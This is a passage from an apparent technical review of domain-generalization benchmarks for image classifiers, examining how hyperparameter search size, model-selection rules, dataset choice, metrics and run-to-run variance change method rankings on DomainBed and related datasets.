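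Li, Wu and colleagues report 69.7% on the reversed domain and an average of 71.2%, 15 points above the best method in DomainBed under training-domain validation. They balanced the training batches in the same way, so these scores don't show how much the validation set contributed. Their rule also assumes that whatever distinguishes the domains within a class is unreliable for predicting the class, which is true of Colored MNIST by design.

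### What a larger search is worth

A method can also win because its inventors tried more settings. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose that the test accuracies of a method's settings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and that their validation accuracies are also normal and have correlation *r* with the test accuracies. A researcher draws *n* settings at random and picks the one with the highest validation accuracy. Its expected test accuracy is

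$$\mu + r\,s\,e_n, \qquad e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of a standard normal variable. The number *e_n* is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, so the winning setting's validation accuracy is on average *e_n* standard deviations above the mean. The factor *r* appears because a setting that is one standard deviation above average in validation is on average only *r* standard deviations above average in the test.

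| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, *e_n* | 0 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.49 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

Suppose two groups test the same method under different names, with *s* equal to 1 point. One group tries 5 settings and the other tries 20. With oracle selection, *r* is 1 if we ignore the sampling error of the validation set, so the second group should score 0.7 points higher only because it searched more settings. The advantage falls to 0.35 points if *r* is 0.5, and disappears if validation accuracy is unrelated to test accuracy.

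In one run, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ERM 100 draws on PACS instead of 20. The extra draws gained nothing under training-domain validation but raised accuracy under oracle selection from 86.7% to 88.0%. The model predicts a rise of 0.64*s*, so *s* would have to be about 2 points to match. (Accuracy under leave-one-domain-out validation also rose, by 1.4 points, but the 20-draw score had a standard error of 0.7.) The finding that 20 draws are enough for ERM therefore applies to training-domain validation, not to papers that tuned on the test domain.

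The same calculation applies to RSC, because Huang and colleagues chose among six drop shares by test accuracy on PACS. If the six averages had a standard deviation of half a point, we would expect the best to be about 0.6 points above a typical one. In DomainBed, oracle selection raised RSC's accuracy on PACS from 85.2% to 86.2%, still 1.6 points below the published 87.8%. So tuning on the test domains could plausibly explain some of the 2.6 points that RSC lost in the rerun, but probably not most. ERM still beat RSC under oracle selection, with 86.7%.

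Budgets can differ within a single table too. Vuong and colleagues chose among nine settings for SRA but used only one for ERM. With *s* at 1 point and *r* at 0.5, choosing among nine settings would add 0.7 points over using one random setting. That probably overstates SRA's advantage, because ERM used its default setting, and people usually arrive at defaults by tuning.

Real accuracies aren't normally distributed. A few settings usually fail badly, which raises *s* without making the best settings any better, so the model can overestimate the gain from a larger search. Some of *s* also comes from luck, because the same setting gives different accuracies with different seeds. Researchers who report the run that won an oracle search include this luck in the gain, unless they retrain the winning setting with new seeds and report only the new runs.

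### Does validation accuracy predict test accuracy?

The value of a search depends on *r*, which few papers report. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, measured *r* for an ordinary classifier with no DG penalty. The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with all but its last block and final layer frozen. For each of the eight test domains in VLCS and OfficeHome, Zaveri trained the network with 64 settings and measured each setting's balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, on the test domain. The settings differed in two learning-rate parameters, weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and a parameter of the optimizer.

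Zaveri compared training-domain validation with two forms of leave-one-domain-out validation. One uses the mean accuracy over the held-out domains. The other subtracts the standard deviation from that mean to penalize settings that do well in some domains and badly in others. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the chosen setting and the best of the 64.

| Validation score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, OfficeHome | Points below the best setting |
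|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain accuracy | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 |

These correlations are high, and training-domain validation captured much of the possible gain. The best setting scored between 2.8 and 9.5 points above the median, depending on the test domain, and the setting chosen by training-domain validation scored within a point of the best on average.

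But the correlation can be high over all 64 settings and still be low among the best few. The learning rates spanned a factor of about 300 and training lasted only 200 steps, so some settings probably hardly trained the network, and any validation set would identify those. Choosing between two good settings is harder. The leave-one-domain-out mean had the highest correlation on OfficeHome, yet it led to the worst choices over both datasets.

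Zaveri then tried to improve on training-domain validation by combining it with leave-one-domain-out validation. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the highest training-domain accuracy, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out mean minus standard deviation. Zaveri designed it using the test results on VLCS and OfficeHome, and made no further changes before testing it on two other datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, which has computer-generated images of the rear seats of ten car models. This order matters because test results used to design a rule influence which settings it picks on that dataset, even if the rule itself uses only training domains.

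Across the two new datasets, the rule gained an average of 0.1 points over training-domain validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did better on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine. Results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 on one car model. All 14 settings it chose had higher leave-one-domain-out scores than those chosen by training-domain validation, as Zaveri intended, but this mostly didn't help on the test domain.

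An earlier experiment in the same paper gave a similar result on PACS. Zaveri scored settings by an equal mix of the average and worst accuracy over held-out domains. With the better of two search methods, this scoring rule changed test accuracy by −0.1 points (interval −1.0 to +0.8), even though it tripled the number of training runs in the search.

Leave-one-domain-out validation may help so little for several reasons. The validation models train on fewer domains than the final model, so the best setting for them may not be the best for the final model. The shift between two training domains may also be unlike the shift to the test domain. And scores for single domains are noisy, so the highest score is partly due to luck. Zaveri's experiments don't separate these explanations.

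The results agree with DomainBed, where ERM scored 3.4 points higher with training-domain validation than with leave-one-domain-out validation. Without Colored MNIST, the gap is 1.5 points.

Zaveri's correlations don't show that training-domain validation is safe for choosing the weight of a DG penalty, because none of the 64 settings included such a penalty. Better learning rates tend to help on every domain, but a penalty may lower accuracy on the training domains to raise it elsewhere. When the test domain of Colored MNIST is the reversed one, this trade-off makes validation and test accuracy negatively correlated. A selection rule can therefore work well for ERM but poorly for a method like IRM, even when both get the same number of draws.

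### The search range, and MMD on DomainNet

The range from which researchers draw the settings can matter more than how many they draw. If most of the range is bad for a method, its average setting is poor, and a search may not find a good one. MMD's accuracy on DomainNet may be an example:

| Source | MMD on DomainNet | ERM on DomainNet | Range of MMD's penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, 2020 version | 39.4 ± 0.8 | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 to 10 |
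| DomainBed, 2021 version | 23.4 ± 9.5 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 weights | 39.3 ± 0.3 | 39.3 ± 0.3 | 0.01 to 1 |

MMD's accuracy fell 16 points between the two versions of the DomainBed paper, while ERM's hardly changed. The stated hyperparameter search range was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the drop. MMD's large standard error is consistent with two of the three repeats scoring about 35% and the third scoring close to zero.

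The old range may have caused the failed repeat, since Yu and colleagues found that the training loss didn't fall with it. If only one setting in twenty in that range trained properly, a search with 20 draws would find none of them 36% of the time, so one failed repeat out of three would be unsurprising. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain well why all three repeats apparently worked in 2020, or why they scored higher than the two good repeats of 2021 seem to have. The code may also have changed between the versions.

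MMD's recovery to 39.3% may not be due to the new range alone, because Yu and colleagues also changed the pretrained weights and much of the training. IRM rose from 33.9% to 39.1% under the same changes, and they report no new range for it, so longer training or the different weights may also have helped MMD. Isolating the effect of the range would require rerunning MMD in DomainBed's original setup with only the range changed.

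The lower range also didn't solve MMD's problems everywhere, so a range that suits one network may not suit another. With the ViT-B/16, MMD scored 64.4% on VLCS, where ERM scored 78.4%, and 69.7% on NICO++, where ERM scored 79.6%.

The three results do show that 23.4% is a poor estimate of how well MMD can do on DomainNet, yet other papers copy the number. In the old ranking that Yu and colleagues compiled from published scores, MMD came last of ten methods, with an average of 65.8%. If they had used the 39.4% from 2020, its average would have been 69.0%, about level with RSC in seventh place, so a single search on one dataset accounts for a difference of three places.

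### Testing one model on several domains

Even under DomainBed's rules, researchers can use test results to narrow the search range. Yu and colleagues propose testing each model on several domains at once to make this less rewarding, because it's harder to find a setting that happens to suit three domains than just one.

To test this, they split the six domains in each of DomainNet and NICO++ into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. From the same search, they compared the setting with the highest validation accuracy on the training domains to the setting with the highest accuracy on the test domains. The difference in test accuracy is the oracle advantage, the most that someone could gain by using test data to choose among these settings. The table shows how this advantage changes when the same setting has to be used for one, two or three test domains.

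| Test domains | Accuracy without oracle | Advantage, one domain | Two domains | Three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 39.94 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 41.64 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 76.71 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The advantage shrinks in every row, by 35% to 79% with three test domains. The calculation for random searches gives a rough estimate of the drop. If a setting's luck on one domain were independent of its luck on the others, averaging over three domains would divide the standard deviation by √3 and reduce an oracle's advantage over a random choice by 42%. Three of the four groups are close to that. In the fourth, the settings that were best for one domain were apparently often bad for another.

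The reductions are small in absolute terms, between 0.03 and 0.54 points, and there was almost nothing to reduce on the second DomainNet group. The remainder can still matter when methods are close, since the 0.72 points left on the first NICO++ group are nearly as much as CORAL's 0.9-point average lead over ERM in DomainBed.

Testing on several domains also leaves fewer for training, and most of the usual datasets have only four domains. Yu and colleagues therefore kept the usual single test domain for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome in their new rankings. So three of the five datasets they ranked methods on have no added protection against a search range that someone chose while looking at the test results.

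## How do the choice of datasets and the choice of metric change the ranking?

Two groups can use the same backbone, hyperparameter search and selection rule and still rank methods differently if they average over different datasets or report different kinds of accuracy. Readers can see how much this matters in DomainBed's results, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published every method's accuracy on every test domain.

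### How one dataset decides an average

GroupDRO trails ERM by 1.8 points on average over DomainBed's seven datasets, mostly because of DomainNet:

| | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO minus ERM | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −7.6 |
| Best minus worst of the 14 methods | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 18.1 |

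If *a_k* is the accuracy on dataset *k*, the difference between the unweighted averages of method *m* and baseline *b* over *K* datasets is

$$\bar a(m)-\bar a(b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(a_k(m)-a_k(b)\big)$$

GroupDRO's gaps sum to −12.3 points, of which DomainNet contributes −7.6. Without DomainNet, GroupDRO trails by 0.8 points on average. Later papers usually leave out the two MNIST datasets instead, and on the remaining five GroupDRO trails by an average of 2.6 points.

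The formula gives every dataset the same weight, but a dataset on which all methods score about the same, such as Rotated MNIST, can hardly affect their order. One way to measure a dataset's influence is the variance of the fourteen methods' scores on it. DomainNet accounts for about three quarters of the total variance over the seven datasets, and for more than half even if we leave out MMD, whose training apparently failed there. Rotated MNIST accounts for less than 0.1%.

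Leaving out DomainNet also changes the ranking. ERM drops from fifth to seventh, while VREx rises from a tie for tenth to sixth. ARM rises from a tie for seventh to fourth, but only because of its 4.7-point lead on Colored MNIST. If we keep DomainNet and leave out Colored MNIST, ARM trails ERM by 1.3 points.

DomainNet's influence comes from the spread of the scores, and part of that spread may be due to DomainBed's short training. Having the most images and classes therefore doesn't by itself justify that influence. Leaving out DomainNet makes GroupDRO's deficit against ERM smaller but doesn't remove it, because GroupDRO also does worse on four of the other six datasets.

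### Changes of style and changes of correlation

Datasets also differ in what changes between domains. In PACS, a sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but the shape of the ears still helps to identify it. In Colored MNIST, the same two colours appear in every domain, but the label that goes with each colour changes. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of change diversity shift and the second correlation shift.

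They define both through features *z* that don't determine the label, such as colour or drawing style. Let *p* and *q* be the probability densities in the training and test data. *S* is the set of such features that occur in only one of the two, and *T* is the set that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

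Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that are rare in either dataset from counting much.

For example, suppose half of the digits are red and half are green, and that 10% of the red training images and 90% of the red test images have label 1. For green images, these percentages are reversed. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8, so the inner sum is 1.6 and the correlation shift is 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both datasets.

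Because real images don't come with a list of such features, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict whether an image and its label came from the training or the test data, then apply the formulas to the features it learns. On digits like those in the example, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of zero. A standard distance between image distributions was only 0.01, because the training and test images look the same when their labels are ignored. When they made the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the diversity shift rose to 0.93 and the correlation shift fell to zero.

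Most of the datasets they measured have mainly one of the two shifts. They then ran ERM and fifteen other methods, with 20 hyperparameter draws for each method and dataset. The network was a ResNet-18, except on Colored MNIST, where they used a small network with two layers. The datasets fall into two groups:

- Mainly diversity shift: PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals).
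- Mainly correlation shift: Colored MNIST, NICO (animals and vehicles in different contexts) and a modified version of CelebA (faces of celebrities).

Each method gets +1 for every dataset where it beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error, −1 for every dataset where it trails ERM by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table shows each group's total next to its mean accuracy. We can recompute the means from the dataset scores, and a few of the printed averages don't match those scores.

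| Method | Diversity shift, score | Diversity shift, mean accuracy | Correlation shift, score | Correlation shift, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 62.9 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 68.5 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 62.0 |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 63.1 |
| CORAL | 0 | 69.5 | −1 | 62.4 |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3 | 0 | 73.0 |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 71.7 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 63.7 |

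No method has a positive score in both groups, and the eight methods not shown have no positive score in either. Across all fifteen methods compared with ERM, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.1, so a method's score on one kind of shift is almost useless for predicting its score on the other.

Counting wins also has a problem, because it ignores the size of gains and losses. MMD shares first place under diversity shift, yet its mean accuracy is below ERM's, because it gained at most half a point on three datasets and lost 4.3 on Terra Incognita. SagNet's win on PACS was a lead of 0.1 points. Averaging has the opposite problem, because one large gain can determine the ranking. IRM has the highest mean under correlation shift only because it leads ERM by 30 points on Colored MNIST.

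The evidence that some methods suit correlation shift in general is weak. VREx and GroupDRO have positive scores only because of Colored MNIST. On NICO and CelebA, only RSC beat ERM by more than its standard error, and only on NICO, but RSC did best under *diversity* shift. Ye and colleagues also selected models with labelled test data on Colored MNIST and CelebA, but with training-domain validation on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. The two groups of datasets therefore differ in selection rule as well as in shift.

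Ye and colleagues mention a concurrent study with mostly similar findings, apparently *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* by Wiles and colleagues. It distinguishes spurious correlation, low-data drift (conditions rare in training) and unseen data shift (conditions absent from training).

Dataset designers want different kinds of shift. *NICO++* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, measures covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs. Its dataset has the highest covariate shift and the lowest concept shift of those compared, which the paper presents as an advantage. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits *NICO++* with showing that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. But a dataset with little concept shift is probably a poor test of whether a method ignores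 a feature like colour in Colored MNIST.

### The same shift with more classes

The ranking can change even when the kind of shift stays the same. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) introduces PaHCC, a dataset that tests whether a network trained on printed Chinese characters can read handwriting. It has 1,000 characters in 280 printed fonts, plus handwriting from 720 people. The printed images are divided into standard fonts, distorted fonts and fonts that imitate handwriting, each treated as a separate domain. A smaller version has 100 characters.

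ERM scored at least 90% when trained on two printed domains of the smaller version and tested on the third, but only 16.4% on handwriting. Zhang and colleagues noticed that printed characters have a uniform shade while scanned ink is uneven, so they converted every image to pure black and white. That raised ERM's accuracy on handwriting to 60.6%. No DG method came close to that 44-point gain, and the DG methods needed the same preprocessing to work well.

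The comparison on black-and-white images included IB-ERM, which is ERM with a penalty on the information in the features, and ANDMask, which ignores parts of the gradient whose sign differs between domains.

| Method | 100 classes | Minus ERM | 1,000 classes | Minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-ERM | 77.3 | +16.7 | 71.7 | +8.0 |
| SagNet | 74.1 | +13.5 | 67.7 | +4.0 |
| CORAL | 71.6 | +11.0 | 59.7 | −4.0 |
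| RSC | 70.9 | +10.3 | 63.0 | −0.7 |
| Mixup | 69.8 | +9.2 | – | – |
| ANDMask | 69.5 | +8.9 | 61.0 | −2.7 |
| ERM | 60.6 | 0 | 63.7 | 0 |
| IRM | 48.1 | −12.5 | – | – |
| DANN | 38.5 | −22.1 | – | – |

The results with 100 classes differ sharply from DomainBed's, although Zhang and colleagues used DomainBed's code and hyperparameter search. Several methods beat ERM by about ten points, and Mixup, which was level with ERM in DomainBed, beats it by 9.2. So DomainBed's finding that no method beats ERM by more than a point doesn't hold on every dataset.

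Most of these gains don't carry over to 1,000 classes either. CORAL, RSC and ANDMask all go from leads of about ten points to scores below ERM. ANDMask's 2.7-point deficit is small given the standard errors of 1.6 and 1.7, but the loss of its 8.9-point lead is a large change. Zhang and colleagues write that every method declined slightly on the larger dataset, but ERM improves by 3.1 points in their table. The larger version has ten times as many training images, which may have helped ERM more than the other methods.

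### Which domains are in the training set

Zhang and colleagues also object that the usual leave-one-domain-out tests give each test domain only one training set, so a method's lead might depend on that particular set.

In one study, methods were trained on different pairs of printed domains and tested on the same handwriting. Their ranking often changed with the training pair. The study proposes a "swap test", which checks whether a method keeps its advantage when other domains replace the training domains.

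They also tried adding a third printed domain to each pair. Fonts that imitate handwriting helped every method, but standard or distorted fonts, which look less like handwriting, made ERM and some other methods worse. A method meets their "Domain +" criterion if adding a training domain unlike the test domain improves its performance. IB-IRM met it on both characters and DomainNet, although it often does poorly in the usual tests.

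These experiments show that leave-one-domain-out results can depend on the training domains, but not that they usually do. On DomainNet, with sketches as the test domain, Zhang and colleagues found the order of the methods mostly stable. Some of the reversals on characters may be due to chance, because results there vary so much. With all three printed domains, IRM's score has a standard error of 10.6 points. Zhang and colleagues name CORAL as the most stable method overall, but it lost its whole lead when the number of classes grew.

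Colored MNIST shows more clearly why the training domains matter. Colour predicts the label in the same direction in two of its three usual domains, and in the opposite direction in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain. When the new domain matched the majority, methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the rest. When the new domain was also reversed, the gap became much smaller. Training then includes another reversed domain, so a network can no longer rely on colour always predicting the label in the same direction, and the same test domain becomes easier for every method.

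### Four metrics on one example

The metric can change the winner even when the models and the test data stay the same. Four metrics are relevant here:

- Mean accuracy averages over the test domains.
- Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any test domain.
- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group of test images that share a label and an irrelevant attribute, such as red digits with label 1. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses this definition.
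- Accuracy beyond prediction, often called effective robustness, is test accuracy minus what a line fitted to ordinary models predicts from accuracy on the training distribution.

In a hypothetical comparison, one classifier for coloured digits uses only colour and another uses only shape. Shape gives the right label for 75% of the images in every domain and every group. Colour does so for 85% of the images in the training domains and for 90%, 80% and 60% in three test domains. Ordinary models in this example lose 8 points of accuracy between the training and test domains.

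| Metric | Colour classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Worst-domain accuracy | 60.0 | 75.0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Accuracy beyond prediction | −0.3 | +8.0 |

The colour classifier ranks above the shape classifier on mean accuracy but below it on the other metrics. Its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every image wrong in the groups where the colour doesn't match the label.

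Worst-group accuracy exposes the problem most clearly, but someone has to know that colour matters and record it for every test image. Accuracy beyond prediction needs no such labels, though it needs many ordinary models to fit the line. It also doesn't measure how useful a model is, since a model that scores 50% on both the training distribution and the test domains would get +8.0 here, the same as the shape classifier.

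DomainBed's scores for single domains allow a real comparison of the first two metrics. On Terra Incognita, Mixup has the second-highest mean of the fourteen methods and the lowest worst-domain accuracy:

| Terra Incognita | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SagNet | 53.0 | 43.0 | 57.9 | 40.4 | 48.6 | 40.4 |
| Mixup | 59.6 | 42.2 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 47.9 | 33.9 |
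| ERM | 49.8 | 42.1 | 56.9 | 35.7 | 46.1 | 35.7 |
| CDANN | 47.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 | 39.8 | 45.8 | 39.8 |

Mixup's lead over ERM in mean accuracy comes entirely from location L100. CDANN ranks tenth by mean accuracy but ties for second by worst-domain accuracy. However, worst-domain accuracy is noisier than an average over four domains. ERM's score at L46 has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the 1.8-point gap between Mixup and ERM there could easily be chance.

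On Colored MNIST, ARM is the clear winner by average accuracy, but no method clearly wins by worst-domain accuracy. ARM's lead over ERM comes mostly from one domain, where ARM scores 82.0% and ERM scores 71.7%. On the domain where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, all fourteen methods score about 10%, which indicates that none of them has learned to ignore colour.

### Accuracy on the line

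Fitting a line to ordinary models makes sense because models that are more accurate on the training distribution are usually more accurate on new domains too. When researchers plot these two accuracies against each other for many models, the points often lie close to a line, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". They usually rescale both axes first, which makes the relation more linear.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern suggests the benchmark may be flawed. A spurious correlation helps a model on the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about their work, gives a medical example. In one set of lung images, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert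 after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube can score well on such images but miss the condition in untreated patients. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes how a hidden variable connected to both the feature and the label can produce such correlations.

If a benchmark's test domains don't punish the use of such features, a method that removes them can't gain anything there. A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a classifier follows colour for a share *w* of the images, chosen at random, and shape for the rest. Shape is right 75% of the time, while colour is right with probability *c* in training and *c′* in the test. Then

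$$A_{\text{train}}=0.75+w\,(c-0.75), \qquad A_{\text{test}}=0.75+w\,(c'-0.75)$$

As *w* varies, these accuracies trace a line with slope (*c′* − 0.75)/(*c* − 0.75). If *c* is 0.85 and *c′* is 0.80, the slope is +0.5. Colour has become less reliable but is still more accurate than shape, so a method that made the network ignore colour would lower its test accuracy. If *c′* is 0.10, the slope is −6.5, and the models that use colour most have the lowest test accuracy.

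The slope changes sign when colour becomes less reliable than shape. Salaudeen and colleagues derive more general conditions. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one condition in words: the correlations that don't reflect causes must reverse or become weak enough in the test domain. Both papers find that benchmarks meeting their conditions don't show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies.

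Salaudeen and colleagues then checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. Most showed accuracy on the line, so they call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. If they are right, IRM's failure to beat ERM on such datasets is weak evidence about whether IRM removes spurious correlations. They recommend benchmarks without accuracy on the line and, according to Stanford HAI, warn that averages over datasets can hide important differences. A later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests building new benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

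### Does the argument explain ERM's success?

Many researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. They reason that if accuracy on the line is so common, harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice. The benchmarks would then be realistic, and ERM would be a good method.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, answer that the pattern can come from averaging over very different test images. They searched several common benchmarks for subsets of the test images on which the relation breaks down, and found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse. Such a search would turn up some subsets by chance. They report that the images in each subset have something meaningful in common, which makes chance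 a less likely explanation but doesn't show how often such images come up in use.

The pattern also depends on which models researchers plot. In the colour example, suppose every model uses colour equally often and the models differ only in how well they recognize shapes. Better shape recognition then raises both accuracies by the same amount, so the slope is +1 even if the correlation between colour and label reverses completely in the test. A positive line therefore shows that a benchmark lacks harmful correlations only if the models differ enough in how much they rely on such correlations.

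Whether a dataset is "misspecified" also depends on what it is used for. Salaudeen and colleagues describe DG algorithms as models designed to avoid spurious correlations, but SWAD searches for flat regions of the loss and SagNet is designed to ignore image style. PACS may be a poor test for spurious correlations and still show which network classifies sketches most accurately. Someone who expects new styles but stable correlations can reasonably choose a method by its accuracy on PACS.

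Nor can misspecified benchmarks be the whole reason that methods fail to beat ERM. If they were, methods designed to remove spurious correlations should win once those correlations change. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, IRM and VREx did win on Colored MNIST, but neither clearly beat ERM on NICO or CelebA, where correlation shift also dominates. (Whether those two datasets meet the conditions of Salaudeen and colleagues is a separate question, since a correlation can change a lot and still be useful.)

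Model selection is also harder on better-specified benchmarks, because training-domain validation can fail on them, as it does on Colored MNIST. This is one reason Ye and colleagues used test data to select models on Colored MNIST and CelebA.

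## When is a difference larger than chance?

If researchers train the same network twice with different random numbers, they usually get two different accuracies. Many gaps between domain-generalization methods are only a point or two, so chance may explain some or all of such a gap even when both methods use the same data, network and selection rule.

### What varies between runs

Chance affects results at several steps. Before training, researchers split the data and choose hyperparameter settings at random. Random numbers then determine the starting weights, the order and augmentation of the images, and which units dropout switches off.

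Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of variation affect results on five ordinary machine-learning tasks, such as classifying small photographs. For each source, they trained 200 networks and changed only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, and on average this caused about as much variance as the starting weights. The proportions may differ in domain generalization, where the test data come from a new domain.

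Many papers run one hyperparameter search and then retrain the winning setting with new seeds. To see what this misses, suppose that a score is the method's true mean plus the luck of the search, with variance σ_h², plus the luck of the final training, with variance σ_e². The variance of the mean of *k* scores is then

$$\underbrace{\sigma_h^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}}_{\text{search once, retrain } k \text{ times}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_e^2}{k}}_{\text{redraw everything } k \text{ times}}$$

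If luck in the search and luck in training each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of three networks retrained after a single search has a true standard error of 1.15 points. The standard error estimated from the differences between the networks is only 0.58, because they all share the luck of that search. With 100 retrained networks, the estimate falls to 0.1 while the true error stays at 1.0. Repeating both the search and the training three times gives a true standard error of 0.82, and the spread between the results reflects both kinds of luck.

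Bouthillier and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Retraining with new starting weights, however many times, gave an estimate at best about as precise as one from two full repetitions. Varying everything except the hyperparameters gave much more precise estimates on most tasks, and 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repetitions.

Each of DomainBed's three repetitions includes a new hyperparameter search. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), which introduced DiWA, also runs a new search of 20 settings for each seed. When Cha and colleagues reran SAM and MixStyle, they saved compute by searching only on the first data split and reusing the chosen hyperparameters on the others. Their error bars for those two methods therefore leave out most of the random variation from the search.

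Even DomainBed's error bars leave out most of the random variation from the choice of images in a dataset. Each repetition tests on a random 80% of a domain, so any two repetitions share about 80% of their test images. PACS has about 2,000 test images per domain on average. If errors on different images are independent, an accuracy of 85.5% on 2,000 images has a standard error of 0.8 points, or 0.4 for the average of four domains. Comparing two methods on the same test images cancels some of this error.

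### Standard deviation or standard error?

Papers usually print a score with a "±" after it, but the number that follows may be a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ from one another. The standard error describes how far the mean of *n* runs is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many. It equals the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so extra runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation.

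DomainBed and the DiWA paper report standard errors. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports standard deviations and reminds readers that the standard error is smaller. *PGrad* (2023), which proposes a DG method based on the main directions of the training gradients, repeats its search three times to report what it calls confidence intervals. For a score of 85.0 ± 1.0 over three runs, the meaning of the "±" makes a large difference:

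| Meaning of ±1.0 | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.58 | 82.5 to 87.5 |
| Standard error | 1.00 | 80.7 to 89.3 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 0.23 | 84.0 to 86.0 |

The first two intervals are wide because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

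### CORAL's lead on PACS

On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 86.2% for CORAL, with a standard error of 0.3, and 85.5% for ERM, with a standard error of 0.2. A t-test divides the difference by its own standard error:

$$t=\frac{86.2-85.5}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2}}=\frac{0.7}{0.36}\approx 1.9$$

Each method has three repetitions and contributes two degrees of freedom, so the test has at most four. With four, the two-sided p-value is about 0.12. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 12% of the time.

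To reach the usual 0.05 level, *t* would have to exceed 2.78, which requires a lead of 1.0 points. Rounding doesn't change the conclusion, because even the most favourable unrounded values give a *t* of 2.74. But a reader who mistook the standard errors for standard deviations would get a *t* of 3.4, and the lead would look significant.

The 95% interval for CORAL's lead over ERM on PACS runs from −0.3 to 1.7 points, so the data are compatible with no gain and also with a gain larger than most in DomainBed. The test therefore doesn't show that the two methods are equally good on PACS.

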